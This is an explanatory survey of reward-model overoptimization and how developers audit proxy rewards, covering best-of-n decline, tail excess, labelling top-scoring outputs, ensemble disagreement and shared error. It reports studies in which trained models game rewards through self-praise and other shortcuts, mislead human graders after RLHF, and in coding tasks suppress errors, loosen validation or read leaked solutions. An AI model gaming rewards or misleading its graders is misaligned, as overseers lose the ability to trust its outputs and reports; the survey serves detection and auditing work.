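In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada derive the crossover formula given earlier, n = exp(a²/2b²). They use the fact that the highest of n normal scores is roughly their average plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. The best incorrect answer scores as high as the best correct one when its advantage from wider spread, b√(2 log n), equals its disadvantage in average score, a. For a = 1 and b = 0.3, the crossover is near n = 259.

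The formula gives the crossover, the n at which the best incorrect answers catch up with the best correct ones, but accuracy can peak at a much smaller n. If half the answers are correct and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, accuracy peaks at about 71% near n = 15 and has fallen to about 64% by n = 259. An answer is most likely to be correct around the 95th percentile of scores, and larger values of n mostly select answers above it. Yano and colleagues describe the crossover as approximating the scale of n at which accuracy starts to fall, not the exact best n.

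They also scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model that answered it. Their summary covers 18 pairings of six reward models with three sets of answers. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both conditions held in about 71% of individual cases. If the scores were exactly normal, accuracy in those cases would eventually decline.

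For most problems, that decline did not show up in the average. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. In the subset with identified reward hacking, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Some crossovers may lie beyond n = 8,192. A larger variance also does not necessarily mean a heavier upper tail. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, incorrect answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high scores under all six reward models. Some of their extra variance therefore came from low-scoring answers that best-of-n would never select.

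### Measuring the tail with labels

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the tail is for each prompt from the proxy scores alone, by applying the Hill estimator to the top K scores. A small K limits the estimate to the tail but makes it noisy. It is also impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the extreme ones belong to good or bad outputs.

Gui and colleagues use gold labels to answer that question. They define tail excess as the average gold value of the outputs with the highest proxy scores minus the average gold value of the whole pool. If it is negative, choosing among the top outputs is worse than choosing at random from the pool. In the earlier pool of eight answers, the top two have an average gold value of 6.5 and the whole pool averages 4.75, so the tail excess is 1.75. The proxy overrates those two answers by 2 points on average, but they are still better than a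 random pick. Tail excess uses the proxy scores only to rank the outputs, so the proxy and the gold label don't have to share a scale.

Gui and colleagues also bound the damage from a defect confined to the top share d of ranks. The loss in average gold value is at most the range of possible gold values times the chance that the winner among n samples comes from that share. That chance is 1 − (1 − d)^n, which is at most nd. If d is one in 10,000, even a complete failure in that share lowers accuracy by at most 1 percentage point at n = 100, but it can lower accuracy by 63 points at n = 10,000. A defect in the top share therefore has little effect on the average until n approaches 1/d.

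No finite pool can rule out a later decline. Maier, Maier and David (2025) also argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they consider severe failure plausibly the default. If a decline does appear, it will show up in the labels, because best-of-n accuracy can't turn downward as n grows unless the calibration curve also turns downward.

### Tests on simulated scores

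Gui and colleagues simulated 162 settings, covering every combination of three distributions of quality, six correlations between score and quality, and nine kinds of error. In each setting, they ran best-of-n up to n = 512 on 20,000 sets of candidates. They counted a decline only if a 95% interval for the drop from the peak to n = 512 excluded zero.

Of the 54 settings where quality was uniform between fixed limits, 24 declined, 20 were still improving at n = 512, and 10 levelled off or were inconclusive. All 24 declines came from Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, and none from normal or Laplace errors. Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom should also cause a decline eventually, but only after n = 512. Among the other settings, 28 declined when quality was binary and 17 when it was normal.

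A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32. The drop after the peak shrank from 0.50 standard deviations of quality (95% interval 0.47 to 0.52) to 0.30 (0.28 to 0.31).

Twelve further settings used normal errors whose spread changed with quality. In six of them the errors were largest on good outputs, and all six were still improving at n = 512. The other six had the largest errors on bad outputs, and four of those declined. The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations, which left best-of-n worse than random choice, because even the best possible output was only 1.73 standard deviations above average. In one of the declining settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

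### Tests on mathematics and code

In a test with real reward models, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored each answer with and without the question, giving 16 combinations of model, dataset and scoring condition. Only one combination had a statistically supported decline in accuracy as n increased. When Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored the MATH-500 answers without the question, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The tail excess in the top 1% was +5.4 points with the question and −3.1 without it.

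The missing question doesn't fully explain this failure. When the researchers replaced each question with a placeholder but kept the usual conversation format, the tail excess was +4.9 points and the decline was no longer statistically supported. When they shuffled the questions among the answers, the excess was +2.3 points, again with no supported decline. In the failing version, they had submitted the answer as if the user had written it. This unfamiliar format may have caused the failure, which would fit extremal Goodhart. A simple preference for length is not the cause, because the top-scoring answers were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

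Gui and colleagues ran the broadest test, using public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. Thirteen reward models scored answers to five tasks, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model. Tail excess, measured in the top eighth of scores, was negative in six pairings, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. A crude scorer that rewarded length, included as a check, had a negative tail excess on all five tasks.

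The table shows the six failures. The last column gives the accuracy gained on held-out prompts, with its 95% interval, by replacing n = 32 with a smaller n chosen on other prompts.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, points | Best n | Gain from smaller n, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
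| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the gains for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B were no longer significant. Only Eurus-7B had a statistically supported rise and fall in accuracy, which peaked at n = 2 and dropped 5.9 points by n = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). In four of the six pairings, choosing by score was harmful from the start.

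These reward models were also poor at ordinary ranking, where guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so they are weak evidence for failures that only the upper tail reveals. Across all 65 pairings, tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 for predicting where a smaller n would help (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference was not statistically significant. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, had an AUC of only 0.355. The data has 32 answers per prompt, so it can't rule out failures that appear only at larger n.

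Failures also depended on which model wrote the code. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For each of the other five reward models, the tail excess was also positive on some models' programs and negative on others'. A value of n that is safe for one policy may therefore be harmful for another, even with the same task and reward model.

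The incorrect programs among the top scores looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer, more likely to include documentation, and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors and to define the requested function. A person judging them by appearance could easily make the same mistake as the reward model, so the gold label for code needs to come from running thorough tests.

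## What does labelling the top scores find, and what does it miss?

Suppose a proxy badly overrates 30% of the outputs in the top 1% and none elsewhere, so the failure affects 0.3% of the pool. A uniform audit of 200 outputs has a 1 − 0.997^200, or about 45%, chance of including at least one overrated output. An audit of only 20 outputs, all from the top 1%, has a 1 − 0.7^20, or about 99.9%, chance. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs to label 9 outputs from the top 1% or about 1,000 drawn uniformly from the whole pool.

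The advantage depends on where the failure occurs. In every row of the table, the failure affects 0.3% of the pool, and the other columns give the chance of finding at least one case.

| Outputs affected | 200 uniform labels | 20 labels from the top 1% | 200 labels from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the top 1% | 45% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% of the top 10% | 45% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 0.3% at every score | 45% | 6% | 45% |
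| 0.6% of the bottom half | 45% | 0% | 0% |

If a failure is unrelated to the score, labelling a top-scoring output is exactly as likely to reveal it as labelling a random one. If the failure is about ten times as common in the top 1% as in the whole pool, labelling 20 outputs from the top 1% is about as likely to reveal it as labelling 200 drawn uniformly from the pool.

What an auditor can conclude from finding no failures depends on which outputs were labelled. If 20 labels from the top 1% reveal no failures, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate there is below 14%, but learns nothing about the other 99% of outputs. If 200 labels sampled uniformly from the whole pool reveal none, the pool's failure rate is probably below 1.5%. Every output in the top 1% could still be a failure, and a uniform audit of such a pool would find no failures 13% of the time.

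### Ranking across prompts or within each prompt

The auditor can rank all outputs together or rank each output only against others for the same prompt. The two methods can put the same outputs in opposite orders. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows two answers to school mathematics problems, each ranked among 1,000 answers to the same problem. An incorrect answer to a problem about laundry ranked first with a score of 0.15, while a correct answer to a problem about pet rodents ranked 976th with a score of 0.31. If the auditor pooled the answers to both problems, the rodent answer would rank above the laundry answer.

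Landesberg found that differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores in the benchmark described earlier, where the judge's correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. If scores varied normally both between and within prompts, the average output in the overall top 1% would come from a prompt 2.3 standard deviations above the average prompt, but would score only 1.4 standard deviations above a typical answer to that prompt. The average output in the top 1% within each prompt would score 2.7 standard deviations above a typical answer. Ranking all outputs together therefore mostly finds prompts that attract high scores, and finds fewer of the answers that selection would favour.

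Best-of-n and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, both compare answers to the same prompt. GRPO does this by comparing each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt changes nothing under either method, so an auditor studying what optimization will favour should rank answers within each prompt.

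Auditing the top scores for a prompt requires many outputs. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes training with 16 attempts per prompt, so the best attempt in a group represents only the top 6%. To reach the top 1%, an auditor would need to draw and score about 100 outputs per prompt, though only the highest-scoring one would need a gold label.

Ranking all outputs together is better for finding a rare prompt on which the proxy overrates everything, because that prompt's outputs take up much of the top of the list. An auditor who labels the highest-scoring outputs for 20 random prompts would probably miss that prompt.

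### Ties and pass/fail rewards

Many proxies do not have a single highest-scoring output. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. The highest-scoring answer tied with at least one other 99% of the time. Best-of-n then chooses among the tied answers at random, so an auditor should do the same. Breaking ties with another judge would produce a sample that the optimizer doesn't favour.

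Some of these ties come from the scoring format. When Landesberg had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge captured 61% of the possible gain from selection, up from 21%. Both figures are somewhat high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Switching to direct comparisons changes which outputs rank highest, so labels from the old top may no longer describe the outputs that training favours.

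With a pass/fail reward, every output that passes has the top score. If half of the outputs pass, labelling only those can at most double the chance that a labelled output is overrated, compared with labelling at random. When a failure occurs only in the top 1% of outputs, labelling only that 1% can raise the chance of finding it a hundredfold.

Failures can be common among passing outputs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts at fixing software from a training set. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the true fix on a case covered by the problem description. In a second dataset, 2.3% of a sample of rewarded attempts were wrong fixes. Labelling 20 passing outputs would find at least one wrong fix 99% of the time at the first rate and 37% of the time at the second. At the second rate, a 95% chance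 of finding one requires about 130 labels.

Passing outputs also come disproportionately from tasks with weak tests. The same audit identified 28 tasks whose tests a Claude model could pass with a wrong solution. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the pass rate on those tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same difficulty.

Xiaomi replaced some of its pass/fail rewards with finer ones. For one group of coding tasks, its graders multiply the test result by a score for the quality of the solution and a score for the quality of the work that led to it. For other coding tasks, a grader compares all the attempts at a task and ranks the ones that passed. An auditor can then label the highest-ranked attempts, but those may exploit the new grader instead of the tests.

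### Reading the labels

The number of labels limits how well an auditor can tell reward hacking from the gap expected from noise. In the normal example with both variances at 1, suppose the auditor labels 180 outputs sampled uniformly and 20 from the top 1%. The difference between the observed gap at the top and the 1.9 predicted by the trend in the uniform labels has a standard error of about 0.22. An observed gap of 3 would be five standard errors above the prediction, while a gap of 2.2 could easily be due to sampling error. Nearly half of this uncertainty comes from extending the trend, and labelling more top outputs doesn't reduce that part.

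The trend can mislead when quality has an upper limit, as in the earlier example of correct and incorrect answers. The auditor can also use the gold labels alone to check whether they still rise with the score. In the normal example, the average gold value is 1.17 between the 90th and 99th percentiles and 1.88 in the top 1%. With 20 labels in each band, the difference has a standard error of 0.23, so the auditor would usually detect the rise. If the top band is no better than the one below it, the proxy no longer selects for quality there, unless the lower band is already close to the best possible value.

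Detecting a rise within the top 1% alone takes more labels because the scores there are so similar. In this example, about 80 labels would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing neighbouring bands can also reveal a decline before tail excess does, because tail excess compares the top with the whole pool and can stay positive after gold values have started to fall.

Neither check works if every top output has the same score. For a pass/fail reward, the auditor can instead measure the share of passing outputs that are wrong and compare it with the share at an earlier checkpoint.

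### Outputs outside the top

In Yu and colleagues' example, the correct rodent answer scored in the bottom 3% for its prompt, so an audit of the top scores would have missed it. Yu and colleagues think the reward model favoured long explanations, and the rodent answer was short and in the required format. Training against that reward model would make such answers rarer, even if every top-scoring output the developers labelled was good.

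Xiaomi looks for underrated outputs before training starts. A coding agent attempts each task four times. A second agent then works out what a correct solution requires and judges all four attempts, including any that failed the tests. If it considers a failing attempt correct, the tests may be too strict, and the team reviews the task. The team also reviews tasks on which the agent considers a passing attempt wrong.

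A failure can also occur at middling scores, particularly when a shortcut earns only part of the available reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such shortcuts in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on scores from a language-model judge that graded answers against a checklist, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They used the judge's original score as the gold value, so the proxy reward exceeded the gold value only by the bonus.

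An answer worth 0.2 would score 0.7 with this bonus, too low to be among the answers scoring at least 0.99, where the researchers tracked the shortcut. But if other attempts at the same prompt averaged 0.3, GRPO would strongly reinforce this answer, and an auditor who ranked answers within each prompt would see it near the top. Neither this ranking nor one across all prompts would help the auditor find a failure that scores near the middle of the attempts at its prompt, though such failures may still reach users if the developer deploys the model without best-of-n.

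### When a shortcut first appears

Labelling the current top-scoring outputs may reveal a shortcut without showing when the model started using it. A developer needs that date to choose a checkpoint from before the problem and to find the change that caused it.

The model learned the rewarded shortcut in six of Wang and colleagues' eight training runs. They dated the onset to when the average gap had grown and the shortcut had become common among the highest-scoring answers, trying 12 combinations of thresholds. The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Shortcuts that had accompanied good answers early in training generally took hold sooner. For these shortcuts, gold labels on a few early top outputs might show nothing wrong.

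The researchers then gave an AI agent the training logs, without the original scores or any description of the shortcut, and asked it to find the onset. They describe three successful searches:

- In a medical run, the agent sampled early, middle and late checkpoints and noticed that answers had begun to end with "feel free" phrases. It measured how often these occurred, examined the steps around the rise, and put the onset at step 91, exactly matching the reference.
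- In an instruction-following run, the shortcut was the word "empower" and its relatives. The agent measured its growing association with high scores and chose step 115, one step before the reference.
- In another run, the model praised its own compliance. Word counts helped less here, so the agent read high-scoring answers from different stages. It chose step 480, and the reference was 478.

In a fourth search, a different model examined the "empower" run, mainly its first and last checkpoints. It recognized the reward hacking but dated it to step 631, the end of the run, instead of the reference step, 116.

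Wang and colleagues therefore advise human auditors to look for a possible shortcut in the latest high-scoring outputs, measure how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints, and then read more closely around the checkpoints where it increases. The fourth search supports this advice only as an illustration, because the researchers chose the four cases by hand, the failed one used a different model, and most of the shortcuts were easy to recognize from wording or structure.

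A broader comparison in the same study gave a similar result. A simple monitor read three answers, along with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the reward hacking in three of the six runs. When it also saw the proxy scores, it still missed three, and its total error on the others rose from 217 to 300 steps. The best version of the searching agent missed none and had a total error of 120 steps across all six.

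### Outputs that fool the graders

All the arithmetic so far depends on the gold labels being correct. But optimization may produce outputs that mislead both the proxy and the people labelling them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 hours of human grading in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the proxy imitates human judgements.

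The graders had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers to questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and proxy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
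| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, although the graders approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs overall. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test that a grader wrote. The proxy for programs imitated how graders worked, so the model trained on it also learned to get past their checks. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

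Suppose graders approve 70% of the wrong outputs in the earlier example, where the failure affects 30% of the top 1%. The chance that 20 labels expose at least one case falls from 99.9% to about 85%. This assumes that grading mistakes are independent, and if the same trick fools every grader, extra labels don't help.

In the main reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code for the question-answering experiments cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The language model could therefore learn only to sound right. The three researchers switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passages to both it and the reward model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%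 during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

The cut passages may not be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues restored them but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The original authors replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help. They also found that the code cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but did not rerun the programming experiment.

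This reply seriously weakens the 2024 study as evidence about ordinary training. It does not overturn the human measurements, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. Chandna and colleagues also agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The risk for an auditor is greatest when the proxy lacks the information needed to check an answer and the graders have too little time to check it themselves. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

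Using a language model for the gold labels may not avoid the problem. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, training with the self-praise bonus reduced the score on a strict instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, but the score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also rewarded the shortcut, though the score on a writing benchmark did fall.

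### How developers audited training runs in 2026

Developers now look for reward hacking throughout training, although their published figures are hard to compare. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes using the model's attempts at tasks to audit the training environments continuously. The developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. In one public environment, the feedback had included the names of hidden tests. In another, the project's version history had contained the real solution.

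Xiaomi's team first used an agent to search for exploits in its environments, then repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent found none. During training, the team regularly audited the model's trajectories, the complete records of its actions. *MiMo-V2.6* does not describe how the team chose which trajectories to audit.

The grader that compares attempts at a coding task can inspect the code and run tests. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, it sets the reward to zero. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models Xiaomi trained, but this could still be a large number of hacks, since each training step used about 25,000 trajectories. The share also depends on what the grader counts as a hack. The team's other audits found that models trained without this grader increasingly suppressed errors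 and loosened validation to pass tests, which need not involve a leaked answer.

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), the Accio Team's report on the office-work model Occamy-1.0, describes confirmation in more detail. Automatic detectors first checked for signs of hacking, such as an unusually high reward for little work. A reviewer then read each trajectory in the context of its task, and every suspicious case received a second review. For high-risk cases, the team also checked the judgement against the raw sequence of tool calls. The team confirmed a hack only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and it marked cases with missing evidence as unknown.

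The team confirmed four hacks in 4,352 trajectories, or 0.09%. All four came from repeated attempts at one task, so they are closer to one discovery than to four. The team did not report how it selected the trajectories, so the rate may not apply to the whole training run. Its definition of a hack excludes ordinary mistakes that earned a reward by chance. The 19.4% of passing patches that were wrong includes such mistakes, so both figures could be accurate for the same model.

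Another option is to have a language model read every output. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, did this for 1,300 attempts, though for evaluation, not training. The judge gave each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 meant a first step toward an exploit, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more meant a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. Reading every attempt removes the sampling problem, but the suspicion score is another automatic judgement, and measuring its error rate requires gold labels.

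## Does disagreement between reward models point to the outputs with the largest gap?

A disagreement audit uses its m gold labels on the outputs that several reward models score most differently. If the scores for an output differ widely, at least one model is wrong about it. But the proxy reward U is usually the average of the scores, so the audit works only if that average is too high on the outputs where the scores differ most.

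Two reward models can seem to disagree even when they rank a prompt's answers identically, if one adds a constant to all its scores. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt from its individual scores removes this apparent disagreement.

"Query by Committee" (1992) proposed using disagreement between models to choose which examples to label for training.

### Why models should disagree about unfamiliar outputs

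Reward models trained on the same comparisons must all fit them, so they should give similar scores to outputs like those in the training data. On outputs unlike the training data, their scores depend more on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Optimization tends to push a policy toward such outputs.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in a simulated world of two rooms, where an agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The agents that generated the training data rarely left that room, and single reward networks sometimes gave falsely high scores outside it. Some new agents trained on a single network earned almost no true reward, but every new agent trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the agent that had generated its training data.

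Language reward models diverge similarly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. On ordinary comparisons of summaries, the largest models' accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning trained a policy against one of them.

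In the same experiment, summaries scored 0.67 on average before selection. The best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the model used to select it, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 according to models from other pretraining runs. Comparison with models from other runs therefore revealed 0.53 points of overstatement, about twice as much as comparison with models from the same run. The true overstatement could be larger, because neither comparison can detect an error that all the models share.

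### Choosing training data and predicting errors

The first test on language reward models, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), used a dataset in which people had compared pairs of summaries. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one on which an ensemble disagreed most, until it had 4,096 labels. Training on these labels did not significantly improve accuracy over training on 4,096 random ones.

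The best data to label for training may not be the best for an audit, because a label can improve the reward model without revealing or helping to measure a gap. Suppose two models score an answer 2 and 8, and its gold value is 5. The label could correct both models, but the gap between their average and the gold value is already zero.

A second experiment by Gleave and Irving is more relevant to audits. They trained a model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and reached 0.36, the highest they found, with 42. They suspected the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support that explanation.

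A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but it could still help an auditor find errors. If disagreement and error both followed bell curves, about 8% of the most disputed 1% of comparisons would also be among the 1% with the largest errors, compared with 1% of comparisons chosen at random. However, the error measure did not distinguish overrated summaries from underrated ones. The summaries also came from an existing dataset, and no one had optimized them against the ensemble.

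In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) compared uncertainty with the difference between the proxy and a known true reward. Disagreement within an ensemble of 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with that difference, but a measure computed from a single reward model's internal representation did. This measure is based on how unlike the training data an output is. It estimates how large the proxy's error could be, but not whether the proxy is too high or too low.

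### Penalizing disagreement during optimization

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, after reversing 25% of them to imitate disagreement among human labelers. When they chose the output with the highest average score from up to 12,500 samples, the gold score eventually fell as the number of samples grew. It did not fall when they subtracted a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores, or when they used the lowest of the five. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

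This is indirect evidence for disagreement audits. A variance penalty can prevent the decline only if the harmful outputs have higher variance than better alternatives. Reinforcement learning against the plain average also increased the variance by about 2.5 times, so the policy was moving toward outputs on which the models disagreed more.

With a variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%. The penalty also makes the policy harder to audit, because it has already discouraged the outputs that a disagreement audit would flag. The remaining overstatement is more likely to come from errors that the reward models share. An auditor could add reward models that weren't used in training, but these may share the same errors.

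Coste and colleagues' setup may also have favoured the ensemble, since the labels came from a reward model and the noise was random. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a more negative conclusion. In their reinforcement learning runs, scores from a larger reward model fell most often when the policy was trained against a single reward model. They also fell often with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and least often with ensembles whose members didn't.

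### Errors that every model makes

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds failed to stop several kinds of reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues give these examples:

- On the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did.
- On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. People had preferred longer summaries and copying only slightly.
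- On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

They attribute this to a known weakness of ensembles, which estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. If every model has learned that slightly longer summaries are better, they may all extend that preference to summaries far longer than any in the data. The models then make large errors on unfamiliar outputs without disagreeing.

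Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove errors that the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing against the average of a growing ensemble approaches the best achievable gold reward if the models' errors average out to zero on each output. Models fine-tuned from the same base may share flawed preferences, in which case their errors don't average out.

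### What the average keeps and disagreement misses

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. In the simplest version, each model's score is the gold value V, plus a shared error that is the same for every model, plus an individual error. All the errors average zero and are independent of each other. With J models, the gap is the shared error plus the average of the J individual errors, so its variance is

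Var(shared) + Var(individual)/J.

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels both the gold value and the shared error, so only individual errors contribute. The expected disagreement is

((J − 1)/J) · Var(individual).

Suppose there are four models, and the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5. The variance of the gap is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and the expected disagreement is 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.375. Adding more models could reduce the variance of the gap toward 0.5 but not below it.

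The table compares this panel with two others. In all three, each model's total error has a variance of 1.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Expected disagreement | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

The last two columns always add up to 1, so the gap varies most for the panel that disagrees least. In this table, lower disagreement therefore indicates a less accurate proxy.

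Within a single panel, disagreement may not help find the largest gaps. If the individual errors are normal and have the same variance on every output, their average is independent of their spread, as is standard for normal samples. The shared error is independent of both. Labelling the outputs with the most disagreement would then find gaps no larger than labelling outputs at random. In this model of the errors, disagreement is informative only if individual errors are larger on some outputs than on others, as they may be on unfamiliar ones.

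### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Without gold labels, an auditor who has every model's score for every output still cannot calculate the gaps from those scores. Each score is the output's gold value plus the model's error. If the gold values were higher for some outputs and lower for others, with the changes averaging zero, and every model's error on each output changed by the opposite amount, every score would stay the same. So would every average, spread or correlation calculated from the scores, but the gaps would be different.

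In the earlier pool of eight, all three models gave answer A a score of 9. Those scores are consistent with both a gold value of 9 with no gap and the actual gold value of 5 with a gap of 4. Even if a hundred more models also gave A a 9, the auditor could not tell which gold value was correct without gold labels or an assumption about how the models' errors behave.

Noise in the gold labels can also look like an error shared by the models. If a gold label is one point too low, every model appears to overrate that output by an extra point. When Afrin and Shihab simulated the four-model example with gold labels whose noise had a variance of 1, the estimated variance of the gap rose from about 0.62 to 1.63. Using two gold labels per output corrected this. For each output, the auditor measures the gap against each label and multiplies the two gaps. When errors average zero, the average of these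 products estimates the variance of the gap without the added noise. The labels' errors must be independent, so the method fails if the same trick fools both graders.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Researchers often summarize shared error as an effective panel size, the number of independent models whose average error would have the same variance as the panel's. In the four-model example, it is 1/0.625, or 1.6.

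Afrin and Shihab found similar values for real reward models. Their four-model panel (two DeBERTa models, one based on Gemma and one based on Mistral) had an effective size of 1.56 on one language model's outputs and 1.49 on another's. Using the panel instead of a single model still reduced the average overstatement among best-of-32 winners from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other.

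These figures are rough because the study tested only one panel of four reward models, on 200 prompts with two small language models, and used another reward model in place of gold labels. Independent noise in that model would make the panel's effective size look too small, while errors it shared with the panel would make the effective size look too large. In a separate test on school mathematics problems with exact answers, penalizing disagreement did not select significantly more correct answers than plain averaging. The language model solved only 3% of those problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

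Panels of language-model judges have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten judges made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and a separate panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, report similar measurements.

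| Panel | Judges | Average correlation between errors | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight judges, Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT, Claude and Grok were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. An audit that looks for disagreement would miss any of these items on which the judges also chose the same wrong answer.

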